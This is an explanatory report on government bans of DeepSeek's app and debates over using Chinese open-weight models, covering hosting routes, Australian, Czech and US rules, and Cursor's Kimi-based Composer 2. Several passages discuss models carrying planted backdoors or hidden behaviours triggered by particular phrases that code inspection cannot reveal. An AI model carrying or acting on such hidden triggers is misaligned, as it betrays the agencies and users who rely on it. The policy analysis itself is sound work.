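# Government bans on Chinese AI apps and the use of Chinese open-weight models: can a model be trusted when its training data is unknown?

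## Apps, hosted services and downloadable weights

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that runs a chatbot and gives away the language models behind it. Since it released its R1 model in January 2025, many governments have barred the DeepSeek app, and in some cases other AI services with servers in China, from official devices. Several of them do not restrict offices from downloading the company's models and running them on their own machines. The United States and Taiwan have moved towards excluding the models too. Governments face the same choice with other Chinese developers that release models for download, including Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM).

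Governments and their advisers disagree about what restrictions should be based on. Some would base them on the host, the company whose servers receive the user's text. Others would base them on the developer's home country, wherever the model runs, and others on each model's test results. All of them have to decide without knowing what data the models were trained on, because the developers do not publish it.

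A government can, without contradiction, ban the DeepSeek app on officials' work phones and let them use the same model on a ministry's own server. The app is a service that sends each question to the company's computers, where the company can keep it. The model itself is a set of files, and a copy on the ministry's server sends nothing to the people who made it.

### What weights are

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. The program sets the order of a calculation, and the weights determine its result. The program converts the user's text (the prompt) into numbers, combines them with the weights layer after layer, and produces a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion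 of them to produce each token.

Developers set these numbers by training the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that over 100 experts helped prepare, describes two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, such as passages of text from across the internet. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. If L is the error on a batch of text, each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight. Pretraining runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge.

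Post-training then adapts the base model to its intended use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training on chosen examples, such as good answers to typical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. A model's tone, refusals and treatment of political subjects may come from post-training or from the choice of pretraining text. Both stages change the same weights, so the finished file does not show which stage produced a given behavior.

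Source code has named variables and explicit conditions, so a reviewer can search it for a line that sends a file to a foreign address. A weight file instead consists of decimals, each the sum of many small adjustments from unrelated passages, and a single decimal can affect answers on many subjects. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, but nobody can recover the full list of documents from the weights. People mostly learn how a model behaves by running it, but this shows only how it responds to the inputs they tried. Researchers also study the internal workings directly, in a field called interpretability, though Bengio and colleagues note that its techniques have seen little use in production systems.

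### Four ways to use one model

The most familiar way to use a model is through the developer's own app or website. DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy, last updated on 10 February 2026, that Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence, a company with its registered address in China, provides and controls the service. In the policy's December 2025 version, DeepSeek said it would "directly collect, process and store your Personal Data in People's Republic of China", as quoted in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, an analysis from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The developer also adds its own instructions to the model in the app, and often filters that block some questions or answers, so tests of an app and tests of the downloaded weights can give different results.

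A business can instead connect its own software to the developer's servers through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The prompts still go to the developer, but a customer who types into a shop's help window may not know which company's model writes the reply. A rule that names only the app does not cover this use. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *DeepSeek* (2025), warned businesses early on that DeepSeek offered no enterprise version of its online model, so a business that used it instead of hosting its own copy would be subject to the standard terms. Those terms gave DeepSeek broad rights over personal data, including the right to train on it.

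In third-party hosting, a company outside China downloads the weights, runs them on its own servers and sells access without involving the developer. Fireworks AI, an American firm, does this with Kimi K2.5. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog's summary of a congressional investigation, Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on US-based providers' infrastructure for an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 guest and host interactions a day. The summary adds that Airbnb had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had not paid one. If so, Alibaba, Qwen's developer, receives no money or prompts from the arrangement, but its training still shapes what the assistant tells Airbnb's guests.

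In local deployment, the user's own organisation holds the weights and runs them, on a machine with no internet connection if it likes. Whether an organisation can do this depends on the model's size. At one byte per weight, Kimi K2.5 takes up about a terabyte, far more than an office computer's memory can hold. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family starts at 600 million weights, which fit easily on a laptop. An agency that wants one of the largest models must buy or rent more powerful hardware, and renting often means third-party hosting.

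| Route | Who sees the prompts | Who can change or withdraw the model | Whose law governs the server | What the developer's training still determines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app or website | The developer | The developer, at any time | China's, in DeepSeek's case | The model's behaviour, to which the developer adds its own instructions and filters |
| Developer's API | The developer, and the business whose product sends the request | The developer, at any time | Usually the same as for the app | The model's behaviour; the business writes the surrounding software |
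| Third-party hosting outside China | The host and its business customer | The host; the customer can take the same weights elsewhere | That of the country where the host keeps its servers | The model's behaviour, except where the host or customer has trained it further |
| Local deployment | The user's own organisation | The user alone | That of the user's own country | The model's behaviour, except where the user has trained it further |

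The middle columns change a great deal from the first row to the last, but the last column hardly changes. When a ministry moves from the app to its own server, DeepSeek can no longer see the prompts or change the model overnight. But if training made the model biased on some subject, or gave it a hidden behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances, the copy on the ministry's server has the same problem.

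Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall weights once they are public, since anyone may have stored a copy. This is reassuring for a government that fears a foreign supplier could cut off its access, but it also makes flaws harder to fix. A developer can repair a hosted model for every user at once, but can only publish a new version of a downloadable one and hope that people install it.

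Having a model's current weights does not guarantee access to the weights of later versions either. In November 2026, Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed export limits that could also restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models.

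### What developers publish and what they withhold

Most downloadable models are not fully open source, although people often describe them that way. Software is open source when anyone can obtain its source code and change it freely, and the nearest equivalent of source code for a model would be its training data and training code. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from fully open ones, whose developers release weights, data and code without restrictions on use. They classify DeepSeek's R1 as open-weight. BLOOM, a model from the research collaboration BigScience, comes with its data and code but under a licence that limits some uses.

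A typical release from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu includes the weights, some code for running them, a licence and a technical description of the model's design and training. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K2.5 under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence that allows commercial use. The technical descriptions usually give the total size and broad types of the training data. They do not list the documents, and the companies do not release the pretraining data. An outsider who has Kimi's weights therefore has no means of checking whether a particular website or batch of doctored text was in the training data.

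*Beijing's AI Playbook*, the report of a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), states, citing federal investigations, that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. If the finding is right, some of the undisclosed training data was generated by American models.

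Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models before release, and that Zhipu carried out security reviews before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Someone who downloads a model can measure how well it hacks, but cannot tell from the weights which training material the developer removed or added to get that result.

American developers mostly withhold the same things. Bengio and colleagues put Meta's Llama 4 in the same category as DeepSeek's R1, and Llama releases include code for running the models but not for training them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the best-known American systems, disclose less and keep even the weights of their leading models private. Nvidia disclosed more when it released Nemotron 3 Super and Nemotron-Cascade 2 in March 2026 with their training datasets and reinforcement learning recipes,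 according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Developers also have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, because a good data mix is worth money and a list of documents invites copyright claims. Undisclosed training data alone therefore doesn't justify refusing a Chinese model while accepting an American one. That requires a further reason, such as the power a government holds over the developer.

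### A Chinese model under an American name

Open weights also let a company train someone else's model further and release the result as its own product. Cursor, an American maker of programming software, did this in March 2026 with Composer 2, a model that writes and edits code. Cursor advertised it as "frontier-level coding intelligence" and did not mention that it was built on Kimi K2.5.

A developer who goes by Fynn found out within hours. According to VentureBeat, he routed Cursor's traffic through a program on his own computer and saw in an outgoing request that the model's internal name began with "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it again. A Cursor executive confirmed the origin the same day, and the co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced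 on his weblog, and explained that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

Cursor's researchers later described their method in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). They compared candidate base models on coding knowledge, ability to track a program's state and how well each predicted the text of Cursor's own code, and chose Kimi K2.5. They continued its pretraining on a large body of data, mostly code, then briefly fine-tuned it on coding tasks. They then used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions to adjust all the weights. Rush's summary for the company, *A technical report on Composer 2*, also names Kimi K2.5 as the open base model. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal benchmark, compared with 44.2 for the company's previous model.

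A Cursor executive said the Kimi base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing work behind Composer 2. For its successor, Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi weights, Cursor states that 85% went into its own additional training. VentureBeat took the executive's figure as a sign that the base matters less than one might think. That may be right for coding skill, but it is weak evidence about trust, because computing effort does not measure how much of the base model's behaviour survives. Cursor trained Moonshot's weights to produce better code, and nobody has claimed that this training was meant to find or remove any other behaviour learned from Moonshot's data.

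A ban that names only an app or a host would also fail to cover Composer 2. Its users never opened a Moonshot service, and according to Moonshot the model ran on Fireworks AI's platform. A ban on Chinese models would cover it only if someone knew which model it was derived from, and Cursor's customers learned that from one curious programmer. The House committees say that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin, which makes it far harder to trace than network equipment. Bengio and colleagues describe research on inferring whether one model descends from another, and on marking weights so that their owner can recognise them, but finding methods that withstand later changes to the model remains an open problem.

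Cursor has since told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", Mint reported in November 2026. It is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. The two companies can keep their own record of that model's training data, whereas Moonshot holds the record for the Kimi weights in Composer 2 and 2.5.

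## The case for banning the service and allowing the weights

The DeepSeek app sends prompts, uploaded files, account details and information about the phone to a company in Hangzhou, while a ministry that runs the model on its own server can keep its text private. For people who would base restrictions on who hosts the model, this difference is the main argument for banning the app but allowing the weights. If the danger is that Chinese authorities might read what officials type, a government can remove it and keep the model by using a different server. According to the IAPP analysis, self-hosting ends cross-border data flows, but there are also problems in the weights themselves.

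Tests of a downloaded model are also more reliable than tests of the hosted service. DeepSeek can change the hosted model at any time, so an agency that tested it in March cannot be sure that the results still hold in April. DeepSeek could also, in principle, answer one ministry's staff differently from everyone else. A downloaded file stays the same, and its developer does not know who is running it. An agency can test the file, record its checksum (a short code calculated from the file, which changes if any part of the file changes) and later confirm that staff are still using the version it tested.

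A ban on a service is also fairly easy to enforce. *DeepSeek One Year Later* reports that the Pentagon's IT agency blocked DeepSeek's web addresses on its unclassified network from 28 January 2025, after staff had used the chatbot for about two days. Queensland suggested that its agencies use device-management software to find and remove the app, and internet filters to block the website, according to iTnews' *Most Australian states and territories ban DeepSeek*. These tools work much less well against weights, which anyone can download, modify and host at a new address. Capital Brief's *Australia's DeepSeek ban 'challenging to enforce' due to open source code* raised this problem after the federal ban, as did cybersecurity researcher Suranga Seneviratne in the University of Sydney's *Australia bans DeepSeek from government devices* (2025), though he thought the risk might be low in this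 case.

In the same collection, the computer scientist Jonathan Kummerfeld called the ban prudent because nobody in Australia controls what happens to data given to the chatbot. He added that Australians could still build their own systems from the science behind DeepSeek. His colleague Kai Riemer objected to the focus on China, arguing that government data should not be stored outside secure Australian systems, whichever country is involved.

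Riemer's version is the most consistent form of the position, and India's Finance Ministry came close to it on 29 January 2025, when it advised officials to avoid all AI tools on office devices and named both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Most other governments named only DeepSeek. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the company's country of origin did not affect the decision to ban it, according to Scimex's *Australian federal government bans Chinese AI DeepSeek on devices*. But a concern about servers in China would also apply to Alibaba's and Moonshot's chatbots, and a ban on DeepSeek's alone covers only the service that had suddenly become popular.

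### Privacy orders against the company

Privacy regulators and government employers both acted against DeepSeek in early 2025, using different powers. A privacy regulator gives orders to the company on behalf of everyone in the country, and must base them on data protection law. A government can tell its own employees to remove an app from their phones without showing that the company broke any law.

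Italy was the first Western country to issue a privacy order. Its data protection authority, the Garante, announced in the press release *Intelligenza artificiale* on 30 January 2025 that it had limited the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot, with immediate effect. The companies had told the regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. They had removed the app from the Italian stores, but the website still worked and people who had already registered could still use it. Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* identifies the legal basis as Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which allows a regulator to restrict or ban processing. The order was still in force a year later. It does not apply to an Italian hospital that downloads R1 and runs it on its own computers,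 because neither DeepSeek company processes the hospital's data.

DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korean stores on 15 February at the request of the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, which never imposed a ban. Existing users kept their access. The regulator found that the company had sent personal data abroad without users' consent, including the full text of prompts, which went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a ByteDance company. DeepSeek said it did this for security and interface design. The regulator considered the transfer of prompts unnecessary, and DeepSeek stopped it on 10 April. The company also added an age check, a Korean privacy policy and a way to keep prompts out of training, and the app returned to the stores on 28 April.

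The Korean case shows that a company can satisfy a privacy regulator by changing its practices. But a better privacy policy does not resolve a security agency's concern, because it does not change which government has authority over the company. Four South Korean ministries, including defence and foreign affairs, had blocked DeepSeek on their own systems before the app's suspension.

European regulators also disagreed about what was unlawful. Berlin's data protection commissioner argued in June 2025 that DeepSeek was transferring data to China without adequate protection, and asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app. Both companies left it in their German stores. *DeepSeek One Year Later* questions the commissioner's reasoning because, under European guidance, a person who gives data directly to a foreign company has not made a "transfer" under the GDPR's export rules. The company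 must still have a lawful reason to process the data and must keep it secure, and the Garante relied on the duty of security.

On 3 February 2025, Luxembourg's regulator advised people not to enter personal data on DeepSeek's website and, unusually, not to install the model's files in their IT systems either.

### Bans on officials' devices

The table lists some of the main bans on staff use, which differ in scope and reasons. The American entries come from *DeepSeek One Year Later*. The Australian entry draws on *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, the Department of Home Affairs' list of orders under the government's Protective Security Policy Framework, and on the reasons quoted in a news report, *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*.

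| Measure | Who must comply | What it forbids | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy memorandum, 24 January 2025 | Navy personnel | Use of DeepSeek's AI "in any capacity", for work tasks or personal use | Security and ethical concerns about the model's "origin and usage" |
| NASA memorandum, 31 January 2025 | NASA personnel | Sharing agency data with DeepSeek, or reaching it through a NASA network | Protection of agency data |
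| Australia, PSPF Direction 001-2025, 4 February 2025 | Federal government entities | Access to, use or installation of DeepSeek "products, applications and web services" | Extensive data collection, and exposure of the data to extrajudicial directions |
| Virginia, Executive Order 46, 11 February 2025 | State agencies, boards, commissions and public universities | Downloading or using the app on state devices or wireless networks | Code linked to China Mobile, and disabled encryption on some Apple devices |
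| Texas, executive order, early 2025 | State government | DeepSeek on government-owned devices | Risks from ties to China |
| New York, statewide ban, February 2025 | State government | DeepSeek on devices that the state's IT office manages | Links to foreign government surveillance |

Belgium, the Netherlands, Canada and Japan also restricted government use in early 2025. Taiwan barred its departments from DeepSeek's service that February, according to Rabiega, Laudani and Veyet (2026) in *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek*. Taiwan has since moved towards excluding the models too.

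Virginia's order and NASA's memorandum fit the host-based position well, because both concern an app, a network or data that leaves the organisation. The Navy's instruction does not fit it, because "in any capacity" would cover a copy on a ship's own computer, and a concern about a model's origin remains wherever the model runs. The University of Idaho went further in August 2025, citing requirements from the US Department of Energy. It barred DeepSeek's language model, including "downloadable 'open weights' AI models", from all devices that the department owned. Even in 2025, then, not all American institutions accepted the distinction between the service and the weights.

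### The Victorian exemption

The Australian state of Victoria distinguishes between the service and the weights in its rules. The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* requires public bodies to remove DeepSeek products from government systems and devices. It defines these products as everything that DeepSeek or a related company supplies "directly or indirectly". It exempts open-source language models if outsiders can inspect the "entire codebase", the model runs locally "on a government system", and the department has taken "appropriate mitigations".

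The exemption covers only models running on a government system, so it is narrower than a general permission to use the weights. If a department bought access to DeepSeek's model from an Australian cloud company, DeepSeek would receive no prompts, but the exemption would probably not apply because the model would be running on the cloud company's system. The ban would then apply if DeepSeek had "indirectly" supplied the model, but the guideline does not specify whether a free download by the cloud company counts as indirect supply. It also does not specify whether a server that the government rents and controls counts as a government system, which matters because few agencies own hardware large enough for DeepSeek's biggest models.

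The guideline doesn't define "appropriate mitigations" either. Victorian bodies may install the app where law enforcement or regulatory work requires it, and the guideline lists eleven precautions for doing so. Staff must use a separate device with no access to official or classified information, enter only public information, sign in with a generic email address and delete the app when they no longer need it. Each of these limits what the company, or someone who breaks into the app, could learn. The guideline has no comparable list for a local model, where the remaining risk is in the answers. It doesn't tell departments to check the model's output, restrict its tasks or test it first.

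Victoria's guideline followed the federal direction. South Australia's ruling, which took effect a day after the direction was published, contains the same exemption as Victoria's, word for word. Both states probably took it from a common federal text, although the department's public summary of the direction does not mention local copies. Western Australia acted on the same direction, but its *Restrictions on the use of DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services* (2025) forbids DeepSeek's products, applications and web services without stating an exemption. An agency there has to work out for itself whether a file of weights from a public website is a DeepSeek "product".

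The federal government has since replaced bans on individual products with a list of forbidden products, which agencies had to remove from 31 October 2025. iTnews' *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers* describes one entry as an AI product built on DeepSeek's open-source model. That could be a loose description of the DeepSeek app, but taken literally it would also fit another company's product that runs on the weights. The description therefore leaves unclear how the federal government treats local copies.

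### Local copies in the Czech Republic and India

The Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, reached almost the same position as Victoria. NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), dated 9 July, covers the company's apps, websites and APIs. It exempts DeepSeek's open-source models if their entire source code is publicly available and the user runs them locally "without the ability to communicate" with DeepSeek's servers. The warning requires operators of critical and other important systems to rate the threat as high in their risk assessments, but it is not a ban. According to NÚKIB, the Czech government passed a separate resolution on DeepSeek for its ministries on the same day.

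The Czech condition about communication is more useful than Victoria's reference to mitigations because a network administrator can check whether it is met. CSIRT-MU's *Warning*, a notice from a Czech university's security team, explains that the condition is necessary because even a local set-up can send web requests to the outside unless network rules or filters block them. These requests come from the software around the weights, since the weights cannot open a connection themselves.

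Some of NÚKIB's reasons, however, also apply to local copies, which its warning does not cover. It writes that a country's legal environment can give grounds to doubt the products themselves, and it describes answers about Taiwan and Tiananmen Square that follow the Chinese government's line. A local copy comes from the same legal environment and may give the same answers. NÚKIB avoids a direct contradiction by stating that it mentions censorship "beyond the justification for this warning". Its formal case therefore rests on data, security flaws and Chinese law, and running the model locally removes most of the danger that NÚKIB attributes to them.

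India's electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in early 2025 that DeepSeek could run on Indian servers after security checks, so that Indian users and developers could benefit from it. His statement is not evidence that the government went on to host the model, though it is sometimes cited as an example of a government doing so. *DeepSeek One Year Later* reports the statement but no launch. It also reports that two lawyers asked the Delhi High Court for a complete ban in February 2025, and that in October the court asked the government how it would deal with the security and privacy risks.

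### The evidence about data

The case against the service starts with DeepSeek's privacy policy, under which the company collects users' data and stores it in China. Some early criticism went beyond what the evidence supports. The December 2024 policy said that DeepSeek collected keystroke patterns, which can help identify a person. Oregon cited this when it blocked DeepSeek on state systems in February 2025, and South Korea's intelligence service also said that the service collected typing patterns. DeepSeek told the Korean privacy regulator that it had written the passage before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data. It removed the passage that February. The case against the service does not depend on this dispute, because prompts and uploaded files reveal far more about a ministry's work than keystroke patterns do.

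NÚKIB cites several Chinese laws to explain why storage in China matters. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support national intelligence work, cooperate with it and keep it secret. The National Security Law of 2015 adds a general duty to assist the authorities on state security. Article 19 of the 2013 version of the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for a Communist Party organisation to operate within them. Article 6 of the Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 applies to people and institutions abroad who organise or finance espionage against China, and according to NÚKIB the authorities can define espionage broadly, with no independent judicial review. Rules from 2021 require manufacturers to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The ministry passes the reports to the Ministry of State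 Security, and the manufacturers may not share them with foreigners.

Lawyers disagree about how far the duty in Article 7 reaches, for example whether it could force a company to build secret access into a product. NÚKIB does not cite a case in which the Chinese state demanded data from DeepSeek. It calls Chinese use of DeepSeek's products for intelligence "highly likely", and bases this judgment on the statutes, the state's influence over companies, and earlier espionage, including a long campaign by the hacking group APT31 against a Czech foreign ministry network.

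The disagreement matters little for data on a server in China, though. Any state can demand records from a company on its own territory, and foreign officials have no practical way to stop it or even learn of it. A broad reading of Article 7 matters more for the claim that Beijing could order a developer to alter its weights before release. The legal argument is therefore stronger against the service than against a downloaded model, as the host-based position requires.

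The best-known technical finding concerns China Mobile, a state-controlled telecommunications company that American regulators barred from the US market in 2019. *DeepSeek: A New Player in the Global AI Race*, published by the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, recounts an ABC News interview with Ivan Tsarynny, chief executive of the firm Feroot Security. Tsarynny said he had used AI software to help decrypt parts of the code of DeepSeek's web version, and had found hidden code capable of sending user data to China Mobile's online registry. This is evidence of what the code could do, and he did not claim to have observed it sending data. Virginia's order also uses the phrase "capable of transmitting", but attributes the code to the DeepSeek application rather than the web version. NÚKIB goes further, stating that data is being transferred to servers of China Mobile and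 Huawei "according to available information", without naming the test behind the claim. The Korean finding about prompts is firmer, because it came from a regulator's inspection and DeepSeek explained the transfer instead of denying it.

Security analysts also found that the mobile apps protected data poorly. NÚKIB attributes the findings on the iPhone app to partners that it does not name:

- The app switched off App Transport Security, the iPhone feature that stops apps from sending data unencrypted, and sent some information about the user and device in readable form.
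- Where the app did encrypt data, it used 3DES, an outdated method that is easier to break than current ones.
- The developers had written the encryption keys into the app's code, so anyone who took the app apart could find them and decrypt the data in real time.
- The app reused initialisation vectors, values that should be new and unpredictable for each message so that patterns in the data do not show.

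The pieces of device information are fairly harmless individually, but together they can identify a person, especially since an iPhone's name often contains its owner's. NÚKIB's own analysts found that the Android app was poor at detecting when someone had unlocked full control of the phone, which makes it easier for an attacker to get past security controls. The warning lists further weaknesses in the Android version, including one that lets a malicious app display a fake login screen. A few days after R1 launched, security analysts found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with over a million lines of logs that included chat histories and secret keys.

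These flaws give a ministry good reason to keep the app off its phones, whatever country the developer is from. They suggest careless engineering more than a plan to spy, since anyone on the same public Wi-Fi could exploit some of them. DeepSeek can also fix them, as it did with several security problems during the Korean inspection. A ministry that runs the weights on its own server avoids these flaws because it uses neither the app nor the company's database.

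### What an inspection of the code can show

The weakest part of the Victorian and Czech exemptions is the requirement that the entire code be open to inspection. This makes sense for the program that runs a model, because an inspector can check whether it records prompts or contacts an outside server, which directly supports the argument about data. But the same program would run equally well with other weights of the same design, so inspecting it can't show what a particular set of weights has learned.

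It is also unclear whether DeepSeek's models meet the condition. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, noted in February 2025 that the company had published parts of its code but not its training data or training code. If "entire codebase" includes the training code, the models did not meet the condition when Australian states adopted it, and the exemption did not cover the models that prompted it. If the phrase means only the code that runs the model, they could meet the condition, but the inspection would not cover what happened during training.

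Publishing the training code would not close this gap. Training code specifies how to adjust the weights after each example, but most of what a model learns comes from the examples themselves. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on disclosure, gave DeepSeek zero for disclosure of its main public datasets because the company had provided no information about how it acquired its data. Two days after the federal ban, Seneviratne had already listed backdoors among the known concerns about language models. An official in Melbourne could read all of DeepSeek's published code and still not know whether the model had learned to respond differently to a particular phrase.

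## The case for excluding the models as well

The case for excluding the models as well as the service starts from the fact that hosting a model locally does not change how its developer trained it. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China argued that a company that adopts an AI model also brings in "the influence of those who developed and trained it", and that the developers of Chinese models increasingly answer to Beijing.

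Supporters of a wider ban do not have to prove that DeepSeek or Alibaba has planted a fault in its models. A developer that hid a fault would know which input triggers it, whereas a ministry would have to find that input among everything its staff might type. If another developer's model does the same work for a little more money, the ministry can avoid the problem by buying that one. Governments often buy on this basis. No bidder has a right to win a contract, and an agency can reject a bid because of a risk it could never prove in court.

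The strength of this argument depends on how likely a planted fault is and how much is lost by using a different model. Nobody has a reliable figure for the likelihood. A government with Beijing's power over companies may not need a clear statute to have a model altered. What is lost depends on the use. An office that wants to summarise letters has plenty of models to choose from, but researchers who study how DeepSeek's models behave have to use them. The case for exclusion is therefore strongest for sensitive work that another model can do about as well.

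Derivative models give governments a practical reason to act early. If an agency waits until someone finds a serious fault in a Chinese model, it will have to track down every product built on that model, and the vendors, like Cursor, may not have told their customers. A rule that applies at the time of purchase requires vendors to disclose whether their products are built on a Chinese model while they still have the sale as an incentive to answer.

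### The comparison with Huawei

The committees' main historical example is network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and years later Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The committees give DJI as a similar example. Its cheap drones had spread to police departments, farms and power companies by the time the federal government restricted new foreign-made drone models in December 2025.

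The comparison is a good account of how dependence grows. Chinese models are also cheap and good enough for many jobs, and their terms can change once customers rely on them. The committees point out that some newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

The comparison with Huawei works less well for the technology. Network equipment needs years of maintenance and software updates, which can give its maker continuing access, while a downloaded file of weights needs neither. The committees also write that replacing derivative models can take months of work, compared with years for Huawei's equipment.

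The stronger argument for excluding the models is that renamed models are harder to trace than network equipment. This is a good reason to keep records of which models agencies use, but a weaker reason for a ban, because nobody can enforce a ban on an unidentified model.

### How the American order came about

In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they had, along with other companies' products built on them. Until then agencies had decided for themselves, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*.

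DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA. The law grew out of a 2017 directive that barred federal agencies from using products of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025), a law firm's account of the first order under the act, sets out most of the procedure:

1. The Federal Acquisition Security Council investigates a supplier and recommends what to do. A senior official from the White House budget office chairs the council, and its members come from the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Commerce, the intelligence director's office and the government's central purchasing agency.
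2. The council notifies the supplier, which normally has 30 days to respond. It does not publish its recommendation.
3. Three officials then decide separately. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defence systems and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems. Each can adopt the recommendation, change it or decline it.
4. The official can issue an exclusion order, which keeps a supplier or its products out of government purchasing, or a removal order, which makes agencies take out what they already have. The DeepSeek order does both.
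5. The supplier has 60 days after notice of the order to appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington.

The first such order, issued in September 2025, was against Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software, and applied only to intelligence agencies. The law thus lets officials act against a supplier from any country without showing that it has already done harm.

Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on 24 July 2026, and it took effect that day. The department made it public on 19 October and published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 20 October (document 2026-21447, docket DHS-2026-0628).

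Agencies had 60 days from the signing to request an exception. The deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. An agency could ask DHS to exempt it, waive particular steps or allow more time (ExecutiveGov, 2026). It had to name the product, explain why it needed the exception (for example, because a critical task depended on the product) and describe how it would reduce the risk by other means. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, approves or rejects each request in writing. The secretary must review the whole order within a year and every year after that.

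### Who has to comply

The order applies to civilian executive-branch agencies, such as the Treasury and the State Department. It does not cover their national security systems or the systems that hold the most sensitive intelligence, which fall under separate orders. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

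A standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30 or its newer equivalent, requires companies that sell to the government to check its contracting website, SAM.gov, for new orders at least every three months. If an order might affect them, they must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors have supplied a forbidden product or used one in the government's work. A company that finds one has three business days to report it and then ten business days to report what it has done about it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* (2025).

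The duty covers only a contractor's federal work, so a software company can keep a DeepSeek model in the product it sells to hotels if it uses something else for its Treasury contract. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, described this limit for FASCSA orders in general after President Trump said that contractors would have to give up all commercial activity with the American developer Anthropic.

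The contract clause calls for a fairly light inquiry, in which a company looks for information it already has and does not need to conduct an audit. A Cursor customer in March 2026 could have made an honest inquiry of this kind without learning that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model. The order would not have covered Composer 2 anyway, because its base model came from Moonshot and the order names only one developer, DeepSeek.

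### What counts as a DeepSeek product

The law firm Wiley quotes the order in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Agencies must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and "their products" from purchasing, but they must remove both those products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Read literally, the order would let an agency buy an American company's product that runs on DeepSeek's weights, then require the agency to remove it. DHS can hardly have intended that, and the Reuters report in KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* describes the purchase ban as covering third-party services too.

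The meaning of "implementations" is a bigger problem. In software, an implementation is usually a working version of a design, so the word could refer to a running copy of a DeepSeek model, to the weights or to the code that DeepSeek has published. Wiley repeats the phrase without defining it. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an audit on a machine-run website, reports that the six-page order contains no definition and never uses the word "weights". The audit is a weak source for a legal point, but its account is consistent with what Wiley quotes.

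A copy of R1 on an agency's own server is probably forbidden, since DeepSeek developed the model and DHS describes the models themselves as a threat. An American company's assistant that runs on DeepSeek's weights and a model made by training those weights further are probably both third-party products under the order. It is less clear whether the order covers a model that was trained on a DeepSeek model's answers but contains none of its weights, or an ordinary payroll program written with help from DeepSeek's chatbot. Wiley tells contractors to look for products "created using DeepSeek", which taken literally would include the payroll program.

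### The reasons DHS gave

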